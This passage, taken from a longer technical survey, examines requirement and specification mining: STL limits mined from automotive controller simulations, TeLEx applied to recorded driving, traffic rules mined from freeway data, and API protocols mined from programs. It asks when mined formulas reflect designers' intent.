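| No useful cap, tighten time first | at most 100 from 0 s on | at most 100 from 0 s on |
| No useful cap, tighten error first | at most 2 from 12 s on | at most 30 from 5 s on |

The fault is obvious when there is a cap on the error. Without the cap, tightening time first gives the same formula for both controllers, because any error is allowed and a settling time of zero always works. Jin and colleagues must have limited the error, although they don't report doing so. Tightening the error first gives a different number for the faulty controller, but someone has to know that 30 is too much. A pipeline that ran without the designers would have stored one of these weak formulas as a requirement, and the faulty controller would have satisfied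 it.

Still, the designers hadn't found the bug by themselves. They had a working simulator and knew what settling meant, so they could judge a run once they saw it, but they hadn't seen the one in which the pressure failed to settle until the search found it.

### Mining as a debugging method

Jin and colleagues conclude that mining can serve as a guided form of debugging. Their slides advise engineers looking for a bug to mine for its negation, for example by mining a settling time if they are worried about oscillation. An ordinary falsification tool needs a complete formula, but the engineer may not know how large or fast the oscillation would be, or when it would start. Mining does not require these numbers in advance. Each candidate requirement also pushes the search towards runs worse than any seen so far, which Jin and colleagues argue guides the optimiser better. *Simulation-Based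 Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (2016), a later overview for control engineers by Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, similarly describes mining as a "more nuanced falsification tool".

This is plausible, but the diesel study doesn't test it, because the researchers report no direct falsification of the same model. They knew the tolerance, so they could have searched for a run whose error exceeded 10% near the end of the trace, without mining anything. Direct falsification can be quick when the deadline and limit are already known. In an example from Kapinski and colleagues, a fuel controller must keep the air–fuel ratio within 2% of its target after 11 seconds. S-TaLiRo found a violation in about 400 seconds, and Breach in about 30. Mining seems most useful when nobody can name a deadline or a limit in advance.

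An odd trace may come from the numerical solver rather than a bug in the design. In the 2013 paper, Jin and colleagues mention other suspicious behaviours in the diesel model, including some "Zeno-like" ones, in which the system seems to switch infinitely often in a finite time. They suspected either an error in the model or a badly tuned solver. If the solver caused these behaviours, a limit mined from those runs would not describe the engine or what the designer intended.

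Mined formulas can also help an engineer to locate a fault after a test has failed. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*, built a tool called CPSDebug for this. It works as follows:

1. Run a set of tests and record the model's internal signals.
2. Label each run as passing or failing, using STL requirements that engineers have already written.
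3. Mine properties of the internal signals from the passing runs. For this the tool uses Daikon, a program that reports properties that held in every observation.
4. Check the failing run against the mined properties, and show the engineer which ones broke first and in which blocks.

In one test on a 426-signal model of an aircraft's elevator controls, a position sensor failed after 2 seconds and a second one failed after 4. The aircraft could tolerate the first failure, so the written requirement still held, but several mined properties were violated at about 2 seconds and pointed to the failed sensor.

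One mined property was that the failure signals of two position sensors are always equal. This would be absurd as a requirement, because it would demand that the sensors fail together. It is still a useful clue for debugging, because it is violated as soon as one sensor fails alone. A mined formula can serve this purpose even if nobody wants it to hold. The mined properties only describe what normally happens when the system meets the written requirements, which represent the designers' intent.

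CPSDebug identified the exact origin of three faults out of four. One of the three was a wrong entry in a lookup table of an automatic transmission model, the same kind of error as in the diesel controller. The tool did not pinpoint the fourth, an altered condition for changing state, because it affected only timing, which Daikon's properties don't cover. Of three industry engineers who reviewed some of the output, one found it potentially very useful and two found it somewhat useful, but two of the three couldn't clearly follow the chain of cause and effect. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) presents DeCaF, a newer tool for Simulink models that infers the conditions under which a failing system would behave correctly again. It also needs a requirement to start with, such as a minimum distance of 50 metres to the car ahead.

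*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) measured how well mined properties expose bugs in ordinary software. Its tool, Oca, uses a language model to read Java code and propose properties, then keeps those that hold whenever the project's tests run. When used to test the programs on new inputs, Oca's properties exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, compared with 4 for Daikon's. A manual check found that 18% of Oca's properties did not hold in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. Oca's proposals come from the source code, where names and structure hint at what the programmer intended. Daikon has fewer such hints because it fills in fixed templates.

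### De facto specifications

The Toyota researchers defend using mined formulas as de facto specifications, though an engineer still has to refine them. In the position paper, Jin and colleagues suggest that the refined requirements could replace the existing documents, and that engineers could use them when turning a prototype into a finished product and when changing the design later.

This defence works well for some purposes. Someone maintaining legacy code wants to know what it does, and a mined formula that survived a thorough search is a reasonable answer, even if it describes a bug. Mined formulas can also be used to compare representations of the same controller, such as a Simulink model and the C code for the finished car. If a formula holds for the model and fails for the code, the two differ, regardless of what the designers intended.

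The defence is weaker where it depends on the refinement step, because an engineer can correct a number only if they know what it should have been. A designer in the diesel study knew this, but perhaps nobody does for old code whose developers have left, and mining seems most attractive for such systems.

The position paper also asks whether learning algorithms could extract requirements without templates, which would save designers the work of writing them. But the diesel templates expressed much of the designers' intent. If a program chose the templates too, the engineer would have to supply that intent afterwards by picking the formulas that matter from the program's output.

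### Mined formulas as regression tests

Engineers can also check later versions of a design against a formula mined from an earlier one, a use promoted in the slides as "Mine for one version, get many free". This is regression testing, which looks for things that worked before a change but not after it.

Suppose version A is the faulty controller from the invented example, and its mined formula is "the error is at most 30 from 5 seconds on". Version B could differ from it in several ways:

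- B has a new fault and swings between −40 and 40. The formula fails, as it should.
- B still has the old fault and swings between −30 and 30. The formula passes.
- B has a repair that stops the swinging but makes the controller slower, so that the error takes 7 seconds to fall below 30. The formula fails, although the designers would probably prefer B.
- B has a repair that stops the swinging and changes nothing else. The formula passes, and it still passes if a later version starts to swing between −25 and 25.

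An upper limit therefore catches only changes that go past the old extreme, whether they are faults or repairs. A test that demanded exactly the old behaviour would catch every change, and so would reject every repair. Neither would reveal a bug that both versions share. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in software testing, where tests recorded from a program's current behaviour can detect later drift but can't reveal faults that are already there.

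The problem is worse when the expected value changes with the code. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this in an air traffic control simulator. One test checks that the width of a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while waiting to land, is within 6% of twice the turning radius. Changing a speed table entry from 230 to 200 knots makes the simulated loop 24% too narrow, but the test still passes because it calculates the expected width with the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed.

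Canedo then took the expected width from published flight procedures instead. Of the 46 small faults a program had inserted into the code, the test caught 8 that it had missed before. In the reverse experiment, Canedo made a good test depend on the code it was checking, and it stopped catching 4 of the 19 faults in that set. The evidence comes from one simulator and one author, but Canedo predicted each result before measuring it, and the mechanism is easy to follow.

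Canedo calls requirement mining the standard case of a limit that comes from the system's own behaviour. But a later fault can't move a mined limit once the engineer has stored it, which is an advantage over the holding-pattern test. The stored limit can therefore catch new faults, even though it permits old ones. A team loses this advantage if its build system automatically mines a new limit for every version, because each version will then pass its own test. It makes more sense to mine again only after a person has approved the new behaviour, for example after the diesel repair.

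The diesel formulas may have a related weakness. They limit the difference between the pressure and a calculated target. If the model calculates the target, a fault that shifts the target could also shift the pressure, and the difference would stay small. Canedo points out the same structure in a standard benchmark for fuel controllers, but did not measure how many faults it hides.

### Mining input ranges at Toyota

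A later project at Toyota used mining for a question that doesn't involve intent. In *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016) inserted a rare fault into an engine controller with 300,000 lines of C code and tried to find it. They already had the requirement that the output to an actuator stay below 150.

Model checking, which examines every possible execution of a program, is too slow for the whole controller, so the researchers applied it to a single module. Without the rest of the car to limit the module's inputs, the model checker tries any value. It reported a violation at an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, which no driver will ever encounter. An engineer then has to determine whether the violation could happen in the complete system. In an earlier exercise at Toyota, this kind of work took 280 of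 the 560 minutes that an engineer spent on one module.

Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore mined the range of each input that reaches the module when the whole system runs. They gave these ranges to the model checker, which returned a more realistic violation, at 1.0 bar and 2,600 rpm. Finally, a search tool drove the simulated engine towards that state and found a run in which the full system broke the requirement. The combined method was more than 20 minutes faster than falsification alone. The comparison took up to about two hours and covered one inserted fault.

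The mined formulas here describe which inputs can reach the module, and nobody has to approve them as goals, but they can still be wrong. The simulator never produced an atmospheric pressure above 1.0 bar, so the mined range was 0.0 to 1.0 bar, although the average pressure at sea level is about 1.013 bar. If the real controller had a fault that appeared only above 1.0 bar, the model checker would have missed it.

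## Recorded human driving: fitting rules to acceptable examples only

The gearbox and diesel studies had a simulator that could produce a bad run on demand. An engineer working from recordings of people driving on public roads can't ask a driver to take a bend too fast to find the limit, and most recordings contain no crashes. The miner therefore has only positive examples, meaning traces that occurred, and the engineer usually assumes that they were acceptable too.

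Too many formulas fit a set of positive examples. The formula "true" fits any such set because every trace satisfies it, and Neider and Roy call the learning problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. A single negative example would rule out "true". Without one, the miner needs another way to choose among the formulas that fit, and robustness doesn't help because it increases as limits loosen. Jha and colleagues built TeLEx for this situation, replacing robustness with a score that is highest just above the tight limit.

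### How TeLEx scores a limit

Suppose a car slows to a speed of 8 in a turn, and the template says that the speed falls to α or below. The robustness is r = α − 8. TeLEx turns it into a tightness score:

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The user chooses β, which must be at least 1. At r = 0 both terms equal 1, so the score is 0. For negative r the second term is larger and the score is negative. Just above zero, e^(−βr) shrinks quickly, which makes the first denominator small and the score high. For large r the score is roughly 1/r and fades away. With β = 10, the scores are:

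| Limit α | Robustness | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −2.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The best limit is slightly loose, at 8.24 instead of 8. A larger β makes the peak sharper and moves it closer to the tight value (about 8.05 for β = 100), but makes the optimisation less numerically stable. Because the function is smooth, TeLEx can use its slope to guide the search. Jha and colleagues report that this made the search 30 to 100 times faster than a method that doesn't use slopes, and that the slower method failed to finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 parameters.

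Time windows need separate treatment, because a longer window makes "always" stronger and "eventually" weaker. For a window from t₁ to t₂, TeLEx multiplies the score of "always" by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(t₂ − t₁ + 1))), which grows with the length of the window, and the score of "eventually" by 2/(1 + e^(γ(t₂ − t₁ + 1))), which shrinks. With γ = 0.1, going from a one-second window to a ten-second one raises the first factor from 1.10 to 1.50 and lowers the second from 0.90 to 0.50. With γ = 0, both factors equal 1 for any window length.

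When a template leaves both a threshold and a time open, a larger β favours a tighter threshold and a larger γ favours a tighter time window. The gearbox study involved the same choice, between tightening time first and tightening engine speed first. Here the user makes it by setting two constants whose effect is hard to picture and whose values can't be determined from the traces.

The limit of 8 comes from the paper's own steering example. The trace has five listed samples:

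| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Steering angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

The template is "if the steering angle is at least 0.2 in magnitude, then the speed falls to α or below within 6 seconds". As written, it applies only at time 0, when the angle is 0.1, so the "if" part is false and the formula holds for every α. The robustness values in the paper are correct for time 2, when the turn begins. To express what Jha and colleagues mean, the template needs an "always" around it, so that it applies at every moment.

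The outer "always" also fixes a second problem. TeLEx scores each moment separately, and "eventually" takes the highest score in its window. At time 2, a limit of 10.24 scores as well as 8.24 because the car is travelling at exactly 10 at one moment in the window. With the outer "always", the formula must also score well at time 8. If the car then stays at 8, the limit of 10.24 scores badly there, and only limits a little above 8 score well.

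### A speed limit from 221 seconds of driving

Jha and colleagues tried TeLEx on a recording from Udacity, an online education company that ran a series of self-driving challenges. In it, one car, a 2016 Lincoln MKZ, drives for 221 seconds on a mixture of bends and straight road. The recording has about 13,205 samples, which include speed, steering angle and steering torque. (The paper places the drive on El Camino Real, a main road south of San Francisco, but Udacity published its El Camino drives as a separate dataset for a later challenge, so it may have been a different road.)

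They wrote five templates, each with one open number:

| Template | Range searched | Mined value |
|---|---|---|
| When the steering angle is at least 0.2 in size, speed is at most a | 15 to 25 | 22.01 |
| When the torque is at least 1.6 in size, speed is at most a | 15 to 25 | 23.64 |
| When the angle is at least 0.06, torque is at least a | −2 to −0.5 | −1.06 |
| When the angle is at most −0.06, torque is at most a | 0.5 to 2 | 1.25 |
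| When the torque is zero or negative, the angle falls to a or below within 0.12 seconds | −1 to 1 | 0.01 |

All five rules are tight, with a robustness of 0.005 or less, and each took under a minute to mine. The paper's time bounds have no unit, but the outer one matches the length of the drive if the unit is nanoseconds. The window in the last row would then be 0.12 seconds.

The speeds have no unit either. ROS's *SteeringReport*, a message format for computer-controlled cars, gives speed in metres per second and steering wheel angle in radians. The same units probably apply to the MKZ, but this is an inference because the car has its own ROS message package, *dbw_mkz_msgs*. If so, 22.01 is about 79 km/h (49 mph), and 0.2 is a steering wheel angle of about 11.5 degrees. If the speed were in miles per hour, the limit would be only 35 km/h, so anyone who wanted to enforce the rule would first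 have to confirm the unit.

In the first mined rule, 79 km/h is the highest speed recorded while the wheel was turned by at least 11.5 degrees. This limit depends on just one of about 13,000 samples. The samples all come from a single drive, so the sample-size bounds from the gearbox section don't apply.

People supplied everything else. Jha and colleagues decided that speed in bends matters, that a bend starts at 0.2, and what range to search for the limit. If they had started bends at 0.1, the rule would have covered more of the drive, and the limit could only have stayed the same or gone up. Because of the search range, TeLEx would have had to return at least 15 metres per second even if the car had taken every bend below 12. A 2019 version of TeLEx, also by Jha and colleagues, builds the structure of the formula too, by combining simpler formulas step by step. This saves the user from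 writing a template, but it also means the user no longer specifies that speed in bends is worth a rule.

The last rule in the table is harder to interpret as good driving. Jha and colleagues wanted it to rule out turns that are too slow, but it requires the wheel to come back almost to the centre, or past it, within 0.12 seconds whenever the torque is zero or negative. A driver who eases off the wheel in the middle of a long bend could break this rule without doing anything dangerous.

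### Could an autonomous car follow the mined rule?

Jha and colleagues suggest using such rules to compare two self-driving systems, or to check whether a driving style is too cautious or too risky. They also suggest extracting relations that "must hold" from good manual driving and enforcing them on autonomous cars.

The comparison works well for showing how systems differ. If one takes bends at up to 79 km/h and another at up to 60 km/h, that difference is real, whichever is better. Judging a style too risky requires a standard that the comparison doesn't provide, and enforcement requires even more.

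In the recording, one driver held the wheel past 11.5 degrees at 79 km/h, apparently without trouble, on one road and in one set of conditions. That is some evidence that the speed was acceptable in that bend. It doesn't show whether 85 km/h would have been dangerous there, because the driver may have had plenty of grip to spare or may have slowed down for traffic.

It also doesn't show that 79 km/h is acceptable in other bends, although the rule permits it in all of them. A car's sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is its speed and R is the radius of the bend. If the steering wheel turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels and the axles are 2.85 metres apart, which are typical figures for a car of this size, then turning the steering wheel 11.5 degrees gives a radius of about 214 metres. At 79 km/h, the sideways acceleration is then about 0.23 g, which is comfortable. With the steering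 wheel at 90 degrees, the radius is about 27 metres and the acceleration at the same speed would be 1.8 g, far more than ordinary tyres can hold, so the car would slide off the road while satisfying the mined rule.

The driver surely slowed down more for sharper bends, so the recording may well contain that information. The template can't express it because it treats every angle above 0.2 alike. A better template would limit sideways acceleration, but that idea comes from physics, not from the traces.

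In other situations the rule is too strict. On a motorway, a car swerving around an obstacle at 110 km/h may briefly turn the wheel past 11.5 degrees. A controller that enforced the rule would have to brake first or steer less. Perhaps that would be right, but we can't tell from the 221 seconds of recorded driving because they include no emergency.

The suggestion also depends on the driver being good, and Jha and colleagues don't report that anyone assessed the Udacity driver. Given a reckless driver's recording, the same program would have returned a higher limit, also with robustness close to zero.

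Another approach is to write the rules from a model of safety. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Rules* (2019) notes that there is no commonly accepted formal definition of safe driving, and translates an existing proposal, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, into STL. In that model, the gap a car must keep is calculated from both cars' speeds and assumptions about reaction time and braking. People can dispute these assumptions, but they are stated explicitly, and the required gap keeps growing with speed even beyond the fastest driving in the data. A mined number isn't derived from stated assumptions, so an engineer can't work out how it should change when the road is wet.

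### What positive examples can teach in principle

E. Mark Gold studied learning from positive examples in 1967. In his setting, a language is a set of allowed traces. The learner sees allowed traces one at a time and guesses the language after each. Every allowed trace eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes right and never changes again.

Settling on the right rule from acceptable examples alone can be impossible, even when the rules are simple. Suppose the candidates are "at most 1 km/h", "at most 2 km/h" and so on for every whole number, plus "no limit". Suppose also that a learner always settles on the right rule eventually when there is a numerical limit. If it sees speeds up to 80, it must at some point guess 80, since that could be the true limit. If 81 is then added, it must eventually guess 81, then 82 once that is added, and so on. Over time the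 learner sees every speed, so the right rule is "no limit", but it keeps changing its guess. A learner that jumped to "no limit" early and stayed there would fail whenever there was a numerical limit.

Gold proved that learning fails in this way for any family of languages that contains all the finite ones and at least one infinite one. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that this result covers the formulas of linear temporal logic, the simpler relative of STL for discrete events.

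If "no limit" is not among the candidates, the difficulty disappears. The learner can guess the highest speed seen so far, much as TeLEx does, and will be right once the highest allowed speed has appeared. But this relies on Gold's assumption that every allowed trace eventually appears, which is a mathematical form of the earlier premise that a system already uses its whole allowance. Careful drivers avoid the edge of what is acceptable, so a recording of them may never include the highest allowed speed, however long it runs.

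Later results, several of which Jha and colleagues list, are more encouraging because they make probabilistic assumptions. Horning showed in 1969 that if a grammar generates the examples at random, a learner can converge to the correct grammar with probability one. Angluin extended this to any formal language whose examples come from a suitable distribution. Muggleton proved that a Bayesian learner can learn logic programs with arbitrarily low expected error.

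Probabilities help because the absence of traces that a looser rule would allow becomes evidence against that rule. Suppose a speed limit is either 100 or 120, and drivers' top speeds are spread evenly between 0 and the limit. If 20 drives all stay below 100, the probability of that result is (100/120)^20, or about 2.6%, under a limit of 120, and 100% under a limit of 100. The data therefore favour 100 by about 38 to 1.

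But the calculation assumes that drivers make full use of the limit. If most drivers prefer to stay below 100 even when 120 is allowed, the same 20 drives are not evidence for either limit. In these results, the distribution describes what drivers do, so with enough data the learner finds the boundary of that behaviour. Whether this is also the boundary of acceptable behaviour depends on how drivers choose their speeds, which the learner has to assume.

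Valiant's 1984 result comes closest to tight mining. It covers rules made of conditions joined by "and". The learner starts with every condition on a list and deletes each one that some example breaks. The remaining rule can be too strict but never too permissive, as long as all the examples were acceptable and the true rule consists of conditions from the list. Under the same assumptions, a tight speed limit is never too permissive either. The bend rule can be far too permissive because a safe speed depends on how sharp the bend is, which violates the second assumption.

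### Choosing the most specific formula

Roy and colleagues look for a formula that describes the examples as specifically as possible, and don't claim to get around Gold's theorem. The user gives their program a set of traces and a maximum formula size. The program returns a formula within that size that all the traces satisfy. No other formula within the size limit fits the traces while allowing strictly fewer possible traces. They call this property language minimality.

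Both conditions are necessary. Without the specificity condition, the formula "true" would be enough, since it accepts every trace. If there were no size limit, the most specific formula would list the recorded traces and forbid everything else. The user therefore controls how far the formula generalises by setting the size limit.

One of their algorithms starts with the formula "true" and repeatedly uses a constraint solver to find another formula that fits the traces. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the old one. If not, the algorithm constructs a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other and adds it to a set of negative examples, which guides the search. The algorithm uses these traces to compare formulas. Nobody has judged them to be bad, and some may show good behaviour.

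Roy and colleagues also tested the method on traces generated from known formulas. They took 12 common patterns from the specification literature, such as "a never happens" and "after b, a always holds", generated 10,000 traces from each, and mined them with a size limit of 10. In 5 of the 12 cases, the mined formula was at least as strict as the original. In the other 7, it allowed some traces that the original forbids. A slower algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the original in 3 cases. The faster one compared formulas only on short traces to save time, so it didn't fully solve the problem it was designed for. The traces were clean and artificial, the formulas were short, and a formula at least as strict as the original may also be stricter than intended.

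There can be several most specific formulas for the same traces. Suppose a formula may contain only one condition, and in all the recordings the speed stayed below 80 km/h and the steering wheel stayed within 90 degrees. "The speed is always below 80" and "the wheel is always within 90 degrees" both fit, and neither implies the other. Roy and colleagues' program returns only one such formula, and they leave finding all of them to future work. An engineer who saw only that formula might not realize there were others.

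Specific formulas give the reader more information, and a new trace can refute them more easily. These are good reasons for a method to prefer them, but they would apply equally if the designers had wanted a much looser rule. The program returns the most specific formula because its programmers wrote it to do so, so the formula's strictness is no evidence that anyone wanted a strict rule.

Roy and colleagues mined traces from a simulated drone and found that the drone either always glides or never glides. This summarizes one group of flights well, but as a requirement it would forbid the drone from switching off its engine halfway through a flight, which probably nobody intended.

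Jha and colleagues give a more attractive example, in which two simulated guards patrol a 10 by 10 grid and each always walks towards the nearest intruder. After 1,000 time steps, TeLEx reported that the guards had never come closer than 4.998 to each other. Jha and colleagues call this an emergent property because it follows from the walking rule and the limit of two intruders at once. An engineer might well want the next version to keep the guards apart too, and would find it useful to know that the current design does. But keeping them apart would be a new requirement, which the engineer adopts after seeing the result.

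### A mined formula that none of its traces satisfies

A miner should at least return a formula that fits its own data, but even this can go wrong. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, gave TeLEx 20 paths of a robot moving along a corridor with an obstacle in it. Ten paths pass the obstacle on one side and ten on the other, and each lasts 24 time steps. They tried three templates:

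- The first limits the position along one axis, x. TeLEx returned −0.35 to 3.16, and all 20 paths satisfy this.
- The second limits both coordinates. TeLEx returned the same range for x and −1.35 to 1.27 for y, which all 20 paths satisfy too.
- The third asks for two boxes, one for the early part of the path and one for the late part, and lets TeLEx choose when the first ends and the second begins. None of the 20 paths satisfies the result.

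In the third formula, the robot must stay in the first box from step 0 to step 18 and in the second from step 15 to step 25. No path can satisfy this, because the robot would have to be in both boxes from step 15 to step 18, and the first box ends at x = 1.69 while the second begins at x = 2.16. The template also allowed the first requirement to end at step 12 and the second to begin at step 20, and Grover and colleagues note that the paths could easily have satisfied that version. TeLEx selected the longest windows available, which fits its bias toward long "always" windows.

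The theory behind TeLEx guarantees a fitting formula only if the final score isn't negative, so this doesn't contradict it. The numerical search apparently failed to find a solution with a nonnegative score, and the tool returned a formula anyway. Checking 20 short paths against a formula takes almost no time, so a miner should always do this before reporting a result.

The second formula fits all its traces but has a worse problem as a requirement. A robot that drove straight into the obstacle would satisfy it, because the paths go around the obstacle on both sides and a single box that contains them all also contains the obstacle. All 20 demonstrations avoided the obstacle, which was presumably their purpose, but the tight formula does not require avoiding it.

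Grover and colleagues propose a different logic, whose basic elements are an average path and the typical deviation from it at each moment. A path scores better the closer it stays to the average. This captures more of the data than a box does, including how often people kept to the middle. It also assumes that people prefer what they commonly do, which may be reasonable when they are deliberately demonstrating a task but less so when they are just driving to work.

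### Traffic rules from a congested motorway

Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021), in *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, learned from far more drivers. Their data came from cameras that tracked 5,678 vehicles on about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, for 45 minutes as rush hour built up one afternoon in April 2005. The researchers cut the recordings into 20-second pieces and used each vehicle's speed and its distance to the nearest vehicle in eight directions. None of the driving was labelled as good or bad.

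Their program needs no template. It starts with 500 random formulas, then mutates and recombines them over 50 generations, keeping those with the smallest average absolute robustness. A formula that a driver barely violates therefore scores as well as one the driver barely satisfies.

For a simple rule like "speed is below c", the average distance between c and the drivers' speeds is smallest when c is the median speed, so half of the drivers violate the best-scoring rule. The program's real formulas are more complicated, but their robustness values also cluster symmetrically around zero, so many of the drivers break the rules mined from their own driving. TeLEx avoids this because its score is negative for every violation, and Jha and colleagues rejected the absolute value of robustness partly for this reason.

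One of the mined rules has four parts. The vehicle must

- have another vehicle within 69.59 feet on one side
- keep more than 25.12 feet from the vehicle ahead
- keep at least 104.98 feet from the nearest vehicle in one of the diagonal directions
- drive slower than 37.93 feet per second.

The speed limit in this rule is about 26 mph, while the usual legal maximum on California's freeways is 65 mph. At 26 mph, a gap of 25 feet is about two-thirds of a second, and California's driver handbook recommends three seconds. So the rule is much stricter than the law on speed and much laxer than official advice on distance, and a driver alone on an empty road would break it.

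Pigozzi and colleagues don't compare their rules with traffic law. They observe that the rules closely mimic a car stuck in dense traffic, which is a better description than their statement that the rules "dictate" certain distances. The rules record what drivers did in a traffic jam. Most of those drivers probably didn't want to drive at 26 mph, so the rules don't capture even the drivers' intent, let alone the intent of whoever wrote the law or designed the road. Using data from thousands of drivers doesn't solve this, because they were all in the same jam.

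The paper proposes a more modest use for the rules, which is to mine them under different conditions, such as in different countries, and compare the formulas instead of the raw data. This makes sense because a researcher making that comparison needs a description of drivers' habits.

In *BUSTLE*, a later paper from the same group, Pigozzi, Nenzi and Medvet learn a formula only from traces that someone has marked as regular, then test whether it also rejects anomalous traces that were not used in learning. The score now penalises a formula for every regular trace that violates it. They report low error rates on both kinds of trace. One dataset comes from a train whose controller should hold a speed of 25 ± 2.5 metres per second. The regular traces are runs in which the controller succeeded, and the anomalous ones are runs in which it failed.

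Here the positive examples contain information about intent, because somebody used the requirement to sort the traces before the program received them. A tight formula fitted to the successful runs should be close to the original band, as long as some runs came near its edges. Nobody sorted the motorway recordings this way, so speeding drivers counted as much as careful ones.

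## Rules mined from programs: when common behaviour is wrong

The motorway miners treated every driver as equally good evidence. Researchers who mine rules from computer programs also learn from examples that may be wrong, since any program may contain bugs, so many of them assume that whatever most programs do is correct. Software is a good place to test this assumption because programmers often leave documentation and can sometimes still explain what they meant.

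The traces here are sequences of function calls instead of continuous signals, and the rules are mostly about order, such as "a program that opens a file must later close it". Many of the rules concern an application programming interface (API), the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.

### The premise and the method

Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) assume in *Mining Specifications* that a working program is debugged well enough to give "strong hints of correct protocols". They shorten this to "Common behavior is correct behavior" on their project page, *Specification Mining*.

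The first example is a small server program that opens a socket (a connection point for network traffic), prepares it, accepts connections and closes it. On one path, a bug makes the program return early without closing the socket. If runs rarely take that path, most traces still show the correct order. A miner can learn the rule from those traces, and a verification tool can then use it to find the faulty path in the same program.

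Some premise of this kind is necessary. Ammons and colleagues first state the problem without one, as finding the set of correct traces from an unlabelled collection. They point out that any collection is then compatible with any set of correct traces, so there is no basis for choosing an answer. Their final version assumes that correct traces are likely and incorrect ones are unlikely. This makes the problem meaningful, but only by replacing what programmers want with what programs usually do.

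The method has five steps:

1. Record each call that a program makes to the API, with its inputs and results.
2. Link calls that share an object, such as the call that opens socket 7 and the call that closes it. An expert first has to list which inputs and results matter for this.
3. Cut the trace into short "scenarios", each built around one call of interest and the calls linked to it. Give the objects standard names, so that a scenario with connection 8 looks the same as one with connection 10.
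4. Fit a probabilistic automaton to the scenarios. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a call and has a weight for how often the scenarios use it.
5. Remove the arrows that a scenario is unlikely to use, and give the rest to a person to check.

The last step can't rely on raw counts. In one of the paper's diagrams, every scenario has to pass through the arrow out of the start, but that arrow has a weight of 5, while some others have a weight of 10,000. The program therefore calculates how likely a scenario is to use each arrow at least once.

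### The copy-and-paste rule in X11

Ammons and colleagues tested the method on programs for X11, a windowing system common on Unix computers. When a user selects text to copy, the program claims ownership of the "selection". The X11 conventions manual requires the program to pass along the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim, such as a mouse click. One of the researchers ran each program for a few minutes, cutting and pasting.

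When they mined all the traces together, they did not find the rule, because the collection was small and several programs broke the rule. They had to remove the faulty traces first. To find these, they mined a rule from one program, checked the next program against it, and had an expert look at each failure. If the program had done nothing wrong, the expert added its trace to the collection and mined a broader rule. Otherwise, the expert left the trace out.

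They went through 16 programs in this way. They accepted the first as a starting point, and four others passed the check. The remaining 11 failed it:

- Six failed because the rule was still too narrow.
- Three broke the manual's rule harmlessly. They used the selection to run a communication protocol of their own, not for copy and paste.
- Two had real bugs.

Nine of the 11 alarms were not bugs, although most of those nine came from an unfinished rule. The three harmless cases showed that the manual's rule is too broad.

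The final rule closely matches the manual, which Ammons and colleagues count as a success. But the expert had used the manual to decide which traces to keep, so some of this agreement resulted from that selection. The manual and the expert supplied the designers' intent, much as the engineers did in the diesel study.

The experiment also lets us compare frequency with human judgment. Without seeing the calculated likelihoods, the expert deleted 15 of the last automaton's 27 states. The expert's choices differed from the program's on five states. The expert deleted a state with a likelihood of 20% and kept one with a likelihood of 5%, so no likelihood cutoff could have reproduced the expert's choices.

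### How many faulty runs a miner can absorb

A simpler kind of miner shows the weakness of the premise more exactly. Suppose it reports a rule only if at least a share s of the runs follow it. This share is called the support threshold. Suppose also that a share q of the runs contain the same mistake. The correct rule then has support 1 − q, and the miner drops it when

1 − q < s, or equivalently q > 1 − s.

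With a threshold of s = 0.9, the miner finds the correct rule if at most 10% of the runs contain the mistake. Above 10% it reports nothing, unless the share reaches 90% and the faulty runs all do the same wrong thing, in which case it reports the mistake as the rule. In the X11 experiment, 5 of the 16 programs (31%) broke the manual's rule, so a miner that counted programs would have needed a threshold below 0.69 to find it.

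More runs help if the mistakes are independent. If each run has a 5% chance of containing the mistake and s is again 0.9, a miner with 20 runs loses the correct rule when three or more are faulty, which happens about 7.5% of the time. With 200 runs, it loses the rule only when 21 or more are faulty, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if the programmers all copied the same faulty example from a tutorial, the mistakes aren't independent, and collecting more runs won't make them any rarer.

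A tight STL limit does not tolerate rare faults, since one overheated run in a hundred is enough to raise it. A tight formula holds on all of its training traces by definition, so checking those traces against it can never show that one was faulty. A frequency miner can keep a rule that a few traces break, so it can find bugs in the programs it learned from.

An engineer could make an STL limit tolerant too, for example by ignoring the hottest 10% of runs, but the miner would then discard rare behaviour whether or not it was faulty. Emergency stops are rare in recordings of a healthy machine, and a rule that leaves them out will raise an alarm at the next one.

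Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because it lets in more coincidences. For example, programs often print one line and then another, but nobody requires the second. A frequent pattern may be a rule, a habit or a shared mistake, and counting occurrences can't distinguish between them.

### Sorting the traces by hand, in groups

Somebody has to correct the errors in mined rules. Ammons (2003), in *Strauss*, a doctoral thesis named after the mining tool, writes that the traces often include erroneous ones, which lead the miner to accept erroneous behaviour. The direct remedy is to read each scenario and delete the bad ones, but the tool can produce tens of thousands of them.

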